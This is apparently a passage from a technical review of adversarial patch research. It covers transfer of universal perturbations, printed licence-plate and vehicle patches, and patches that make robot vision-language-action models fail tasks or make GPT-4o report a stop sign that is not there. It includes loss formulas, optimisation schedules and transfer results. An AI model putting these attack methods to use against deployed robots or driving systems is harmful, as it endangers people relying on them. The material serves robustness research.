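A patch can work on almost any photograph and still fail on another model. Experiments with universal perturbations, in which one faint pattern has to work on every image, separate failure on new images from failure on new models well. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported success separately for the images used to make the pattern and for unseen images. It found that a pattern made from 500 images could fool a classifier on more than 30% of unseen images.

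In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared patterns made from 500 images with patterns made from 10,000. The table gives their results for a standard gradient method with VGG16 as the surrogate. Each figure is the share of 50,000 unseen photographs whose label changed.

| Images used | VGG16 (surrogate) | VGG19 | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
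|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 73.1% | 56.0% | 34.6% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| 10,000 | 92.8% | 83.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 44.4% |

When optimised on 10,000 images, the pattern changed VGG16's label on 93% of new photographs, so it was no longer overfitting much to the images. But it changed the label on fewer than half of the same photographs when AlexNet, GoogLeNet or ResNet-152 classified them. Testing held-out images on VGG16 would not reveal this weakness, so the pattern must also be tested on held-out models.

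The row for 500 images is harder to interpret. Both runs lasted 20 epochs with batches of 125, so the small set got 80 updates and the large one got 1,600. Some of the difference may come from stopping the smaller run too soon. A fair comparison would have used the same number of updates for both.

In a small test of the same kind, the licence-plate study's disruption patch lowered the confidence of the detector used in the optimisation by 20.5%, and that of a larger version of the same detector by 14.2%. About 70% of the effect carried over, but the two detectors are very closely related. Kalidasu and Ganapathy don't claim that their patches would work on other plate readers, vehicles or plates.

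### Printed and photographed

The same software also pastes the patch into both the training and held-out photographs, so the validation loss can't reflect errors in the printed colours or changes introduced by the camera. Kalidasu and Ganapathy measured both digital and printed versions.

| Effect | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings, disruption patch | 72.5% | 49.2% |
| Fall in correct readings, impersonation patch | 56.7% | 39.8% |
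| Chosen false number reported | 15.9% | 13.8% |
| Fall in detector confidence, disruption patch | 23.4% | 17.8% |

The printed tests also included drone photographs from above, so not all of the gap comes from printing. The printed disruption patch reduced correct readings by 60% in full sun but increased them by 35% at night with a camera flash. The plate reflects the flash strongly and the printed rim doesn't, so the characters stood out, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the rim helped the detector to find the plate. The 300 photographs included night scenes, but the rim was pasted onto them digitally, so it didn't respond to a flash.

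Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) measured larger losses in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, where they tested patches on five objects and two detectors. Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with a printed one, so less than a quarter of the effect survived printing. They report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. But 78% of pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of how serious the printer's colour errors were.

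The camera can affect a patch's success as much as the printer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) photographed the same printed patches with six cameras, taking 20 pictures with each. The 2019 person-hiding patch succeeded in 19.7% of cases on digital test images and in 0% to 35% of photographs, depending on the camera. T-SEA succeeded in 44.5% of cases digitally, but failed in every photograph from five cameras and succeeded in one of 20 from the sixth. Held-out digital images would therefore have favoured T-SEA, even though it did worse in photographs.

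Woo and Lee found a similar reversal between positions. In digital tests, strips on the ground around a car lowered the detector's confidence by 85.5%, compared with 72.6% for a patch on the roof. In street tests with printed patches, the roof patch reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level, while the ground strips reduced it only to 43% in one test and 75% in another. Small placement errors probably affect the strips more, because a roof patch moves with the car.

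A tester could print patches from several epochs and use photographs to choose between them, but this takes more photographs than most studies have. With 20 photographs, a measured success rate of 35% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) had this problem with printed decals on model cars. Its simulated success rate was 12.1% and the upper limit from its physical tests was 13.3%, so the sample was too small to show whether printing had weakened the decals.

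## Patches for robots and driving models: staged objectives and long schedules

A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls a robot using camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate". At each time step, it takes the current image and outputs the next small movement. OpenVLA, the open model that most of the attacks below target, outputs three changes in the gripper's position, three in its rotation, and a command to open or close it. It picks each position and rotation change from 256 possible values, so each step resembles a set of classification problems.

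An attacker can compute a loss and its gradient for one frame in the usual way, but whether the robot succeeds depends on the whole run. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most of these studies use, a run lasts up to 220 steps in the Spatial tasks and up to 520 in the Long ones. Every movement changes the next image, so a small error may grow, or the model may then correct it. Backpropagation doesn't normally pass through the simulator or the physical world, so attackers usually optimise the patch on separate frames and count failed tasks afterwards.

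### When larger errors cause fewer failures

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, measured the effects of patches on both single frames and whole runs. They scored each frame by the gap between the predicted and correct actions, as a share of the largest possible gap. A patch optimised to turn the gripper away from its correct direction scored 14.5% and made 89.7% of tasks fail, while one optimised with an ordinary classification loss scored 11.4% but made 99.5% fail. The patch with the lower frame score also caused more failures on the Long tasks, which supplied the training images, so a change of model or task doesn't explain the result.

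Some errors cause fewer failures than others. When Wang and colleagues forced one of the seven outputs towards a fixed value, the failure rate was usually above 87%, but it was 67.6% for a rotation that many tasks don't need. They still used the frame score to choose the number of updates per batch. They settled on 50 because the score rose more slowly after that, but this doesn't show whether more updates would have caused more failures.

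### Training on a robot model's ancestor

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, made patches without using any robot model. Developers make most VLA models by taking a public vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, and training it further on robot data. The robot models OpenVLA and UniVLA both come from Prismatic-7B. Pang and colleagues optimised patches on Prismatic-7B, hoping that the models built from it still represent images in much the same way.

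Prismatic-7B is thus a surrogate that can't move a robot, so there is no action loss to compute. The attack works on visual tokens instead. The model divides the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and represents each square as a list of numbers, called a token. The first loss compares the tokens with and without the patch:

L_vis = L_match + 2 · (average cosine similarity of tokens at the same position)

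L_match is the average log-probability of pairing each clean token with the patched token at its own position. Lowering it scrambles the link between position and content, and lowering the second term makes the tokens less like the originals. The patch covers 5% of the image, so it has to disturb tokens far outside its own area to lower the loss much.

The schedule is fixed at 3,500 outer steps. At each step, the software draws four frames and uses them for four patch updates, each averaged over eight random transformations, as in EoT. A full run makes 14,000 updates and uses 448,000 patched images. The learning rate rises for 100 outer steps, then falls along a cosine curve whose length depends on the planned number of steps. As with Auto-PGD, a patch saved at step 1,000 therefore differs from the one a 1,000-step run would have produced.

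The published algorithm returns both the final patch and the "best-scoring" one, but doesn't define the score. Under the study's assumptions, the score would have to come from the ancestor model, so it would have all the weaknesses of judging an attack on a surrogate.

### A second loss behind a gate

The second loss weakens the visual evidence for what the instruction mentions. For each frame, the software lists the object, an attribute and its relation to other objects. It then measures how closely the image's internal signals in a middle layer match the model's own vectors for those words. If S is that score, the loss is

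L_sem = softplus((S_patched − S_clean + 5) / 0.5) + softplus((S_patched − S_target) / 0.5)

S_target is the 10th percentile of the scores for clean images. The first term sets a goal of lowering the score by 5, and the second sets a fixed ceiling.

Softplus(u) is log(1 + e^u). A simpler choice would be max(0, u), which becomes constant once the attack meets the goal, as Carlini and Wagner's loss does at its margin. The table gives the size of the first term's gradient with respect to S_patched under each choice.

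| Fall in the score | Gradient with max(0, u) | Gradient with softplus |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.76 |
| 5.5 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.005 |

With softplus, the attack continues to lower the score briefly after meeting the goal. Once the score has fallen by 8, the gradient is 0.25% of its maximum, so the visual loss probably determines almost all of the update.

Pang and colleagues found that the pixel changes that serve one loss are largely unrelated to those that serve the other. To protect the progress made on the first, they add the second only under two conditions:

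L = L_vis + β · 0.5 · L_sem

Here β is 1 if the run has passed step 300 and a moving average of the similarity between clean and patched tokens is at or below 0.45. Otherwise β is 0. Suppose the average gives its old value a weight of 0.9 and each new measurement a weight of 0.1. If the average is 0.50 after step 300, three measurements of 0.30 bring it to 0.48, 0.462 and 0.446, so β becomes 1 at the third measurement rather than after a single lucky placement of the patch.

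The software checks the condition at every random transformation, so it can stop applying the second loss if the similarity rises again. If the average never falls to 0.45, the software never applies the second loss, but the run still continues to step 3,500.

On the Spatial tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 39.0% of runs against the full method, 42.8% without the gate and 47.0% when both losses applied from the start. It succeeded in 42.0% against the visual loss alone, so adding the second loss from the start made the attack weaker than leaving it out. With 500 runs per version, the 3.8-point difference between the full method and the version without the gate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence for the gate is weak. The evidence against starting with both losses is stronger, since that version differs from the full method by 8.0 points.

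Removing the gate also lowered the semantic score further but weakened the attack, so an attacker who used that score to choose between the two patches would have picked the weaker one.

### How much the optimisation added

A patch can make a robot fail just by hiding part of the scene or by looking unfamiliar. Pang and colleagues therefore also tested random-noise and plain grey patches of the same size, placed at random positions. The table gives average task success across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with the optimised patches trained on LIBERO images.

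| Patch | OpenVLA | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.75% | 93.08% |
| Random noise | 48.98% | 67.55% |
| Plain grey | 48.15% | 74.35% |
| Optimised, second loss only | 41.40% | 56.50% |
| Optimised, visual loss only | 35.50% | 48.05% |
| Optimised, both losses | 33.20% | 45.95% |

OpenVLA lost about 21 points with the grey patch and 36 with the best patch, so optimisation accounts for about 15. UniVLA lost 19 points with the grey patch, and optimisation added another 28. Comparing the optimised patch only with a clean scene would have made the effect of optimisation on OpenVLA look more than twice as large as it was.

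The effect of random noise varies widely between studies. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests, it raised the failure rate by only 5 points, probably because they placed the patch where it hid neither the objects nor the robot. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that its patches raised OpenVLA's failure rate by about 75 points over a clean scene and 53 over random noise, so noise alone raised it by about 22 points.

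Pang and colleagues' best patch lowered success by 27 points more than random noise did on the Spatial tasks, the largest gap, and by 8 points more on the Long tasks, the smallest. They suggest that long tasks fail for many reasons besides poor perception. But OpenVLA completed only 21.5% of Long tasks with random noise in view, which left little room for a further drop. Relative to random noise, the optimised patch cut success by about 40% on both sets of tasks.

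### Where the patches failed to transfer

Optimising the patches on the right ancestor model was essential. When Pang and colleagues optimised patches with both losses on LLaVA-1.5, which has a similar language model to OpenVLA but a different image encoder, the patches left OpenVLA at 43.8%. Patches optimised on PaliGemma, which differs in both parts, left it at 48.7%, no better than random noise. The image encoder therefore seems to matter a lot, as one would expect for an attack on visual tokens.

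Optimising patches on a robot model's ancestor did not always work, however. The robot model π0.5 comes from PaliGemma, but it completed 93.6% of tasks when shown patches optimised on PaliGemma, compared with 94.6% with random noise and 96.6% with no patch. Pang and colleagues give two reasons. Training π0.5 changed a large part of PaliGemma's weights, so the two models no longer represent images alike. π0.5 also produces its movements by refining a noisy initial version over several steps, which may smooth out the patch's effect.

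They didn't test these explanations separately, and the second can't be a general protection. Yang, Liu and colleagues (*Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, 2026) attacked π0, a related model that refines its movements in a similar way, by placing a patterned ball in the robot's workspace. Success on simple scenes fell by about 40 points. However, they optimised the pattern on π0 itself. They also didn't test a plain ball, so some of the fall may come from the ball's presence. A poor schedule could also explain the π0.5 result, since nobody measured success at other numbers of steps.

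### Patches fitted to the start of a run

Pang and colleagues trained their patches only on the first frame of each demonstration, 500 frames in the Spatial case. The patches still worked during runs in which the arm moved and the scene changed. For patches trained with both losses, using real-world robot images instead of LIBERO gave almost the same result on OpenVLA (32.9% against 33.2%), so these patches had not overfitted much to one set of scenes.

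A harder test is to optimise the patch on the start of a single run and measure its effect on the rest. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), a different team from the 2024 one, did this with the first 10 to 40 frames in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They used OpenVLA's internal signals to position the patch, then optimised its content to shift the model's attention away from the objects in the instruction and bend the arm's path. The table compares their average failure rate with that of a 2024 method optimised on the same frames.

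| Frames used | 2026 method | 2024 method (UADA) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.7% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 72.7% | 42.4% |
| 30 | 81.0% | 58.9% |
| 40 | 80.7% | 56.5% |

Ten frames were too few for either method. The patches may have overfitted to the opening of the run, and those frames may also contain too little movement to show which disturbances matter. The small decline at 40 frames is not evidence of overfitting. The researchers point out that a later start leaves the patch less of the run to affect, and a difference of 0.3 points is well within chance for the 2026 method.

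With 10 frames, the 2024 method's reported failure rate on Long tasks was only 12%, although OpenVLA fails nearly half of them without any patch. The reported rates may therefore count only runs that would otherwise have succeeded. None of the tests compared the patch with a grey or random one, including the tests with printed patches, where success fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another.

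Each patch had 50 iterations of optimisation, and the learning rate fell by 5% after each one. Continuing on that schedule would have changed little, because all further iterations together could add only about 8% to the sum of the learning rates. A slower decay might have produced a different patch. Every prefix length had the same 50 iterations, so the experiment also can't show whether longer optimisation on ten frames makes the overfitting worse.

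### A patch that shrinks to a size limit

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o, report a stop sign that wasn't there when answering questions about driving scenes. Their method changes both the patch's outline and its content, and uses a separate stopping rule for the outline.

The software gives every pixel a value, highest at the centre of the chosen region, and includes in the patch all pixels whose value reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.002 per iteration, so the patch shrinks. The gradient raises the values of pixels that help the attack, which keeps them in the patch for longer. The patch stops shrinking once its area is no larger than that of a 120 by 120 pixel square, about 1% of the image, but its content keeps changing until iteration 300.

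If the initial spread of 0.2 is a fraction of the image's width and height, the patch initially covers about 13% of the image. Without the gradient's effect, it would shrink to 1% after about 180 iterations, leaving 120 to optimise the content in its final shape. The gradient makes the number of remaining iterations vary between photographs. This variation probably matters little here, because each pixel must stay within 16 brightness levels of the original and can cross that range in 32 iterations.

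The area rule limits how conspicuous the patch is but doesn't detect convergence. In a test on 100 photographs, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 33% of the time when the patch was limited to 90 by 90 pixels, 36% at 120 by 120 and 42% at 150 by 150. Adapting the patch's outline helped modestly, raising success on GPT-4o from 37.9% with a fixed square to 40.3%, and on three other models by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

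Guo and colleagues tested the first frame of each of 992 driving scenes. They also asked the models what the car should do next, and the attack succeeded on GPT-4o in 37.4% of cases. But they didn't simulate a drive, in which the model might have corrected its error over the next few frames.

### Whole runs as a stopping signal

The most direct remedy is to put complete runs inside the optimisation, as Yang and colleagues did. Success or failure has no gradient, so they estimated one. For each update, they made a small random change to every pixel of the pattern, then did one run with those changes and another with the opposite changes. The difference between the two losses indicates which direction is better. Each combination of model and task took 500 iterations, or about a week on one graphics processor.

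The loss combines task failure with deviation from the normal path and jerky movement. On the robot model RDT in simple scenes, the full attack lowered success by 32.3 points. Removing the task-failure term reduced that drop to 18.6 points but barely changed the path deviation, which went from 0.19 to 0.18. An attacker who monitored the path would therefore have seen almost no difference between the two attacks.

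However, task failure informs an update only if one of the two runs succeeds and the other fails. If runs fail independently, this happens in half of the updates when the failure rate is 50%, but in only 18% when it is 90%. The estimate therefore becomes less informative as the attack improves.

A less demanding approach is to optimise on frames and use runs only to choose the stopping point. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that success on a single frame is insufficient, and they plot task failure against optimisation time for several attacks on OpenVLA. Their method, which searches among natural-looking images, reached a high failure rate within minutes, while methods that change pixels directly took hours. *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which makes slight changes to the camera image, compared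 task failure across iteration counts and found that fewer than six iterations worked well. Both results come from attacks with access to the model under test, so they don't show how long to optimise a patch on an ancestor of that model.

Pang and colleagues' full evaluation takes 2,000 runs per patch on each robot model. Repeating it every 500 outer steps would take 14,000 runs. A tester could instead try each saved patch on the same 100 runs, with the same object layouts and patch positions. The standard error would be about 5 points, small enough to detect a collapse in task success like the one between 5,000 and 10,000 updates in Wu and colleagues' robot attack. The tester could then evaluate the best two or three patches on a larger set of new runs. For ancestor patches, a researcher could choose the number of steps on OpenVLA and measure the result on UniVLA.

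A graded score would make each run more informative. Han and colleagues recorded the share of steps at which the robot made the attacker's chosen movement. It was 25% without a patch, 67% with a patch made without gradients and 82% with a gradient-based patch, and failure rates rose in the same order. Such a score still needs checking against failures, because Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a larger action error can come with fewer failed tasks.

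None of this shows whether 3,500 outer steps were too many or too few. Transfer from Prismatic-7B to OpenVLA might have peaked at step 1,000, or still have been rising at the end. The comparison between the two losses also depends on the schedule. Pang and colleagues attribute the second loss's weaker results to a long and noisy gradient path, and a noisy gradient usually needs more updates. In targeted attacks on classifiers, a loss that was barely better after 20 iterations was much better after 300.
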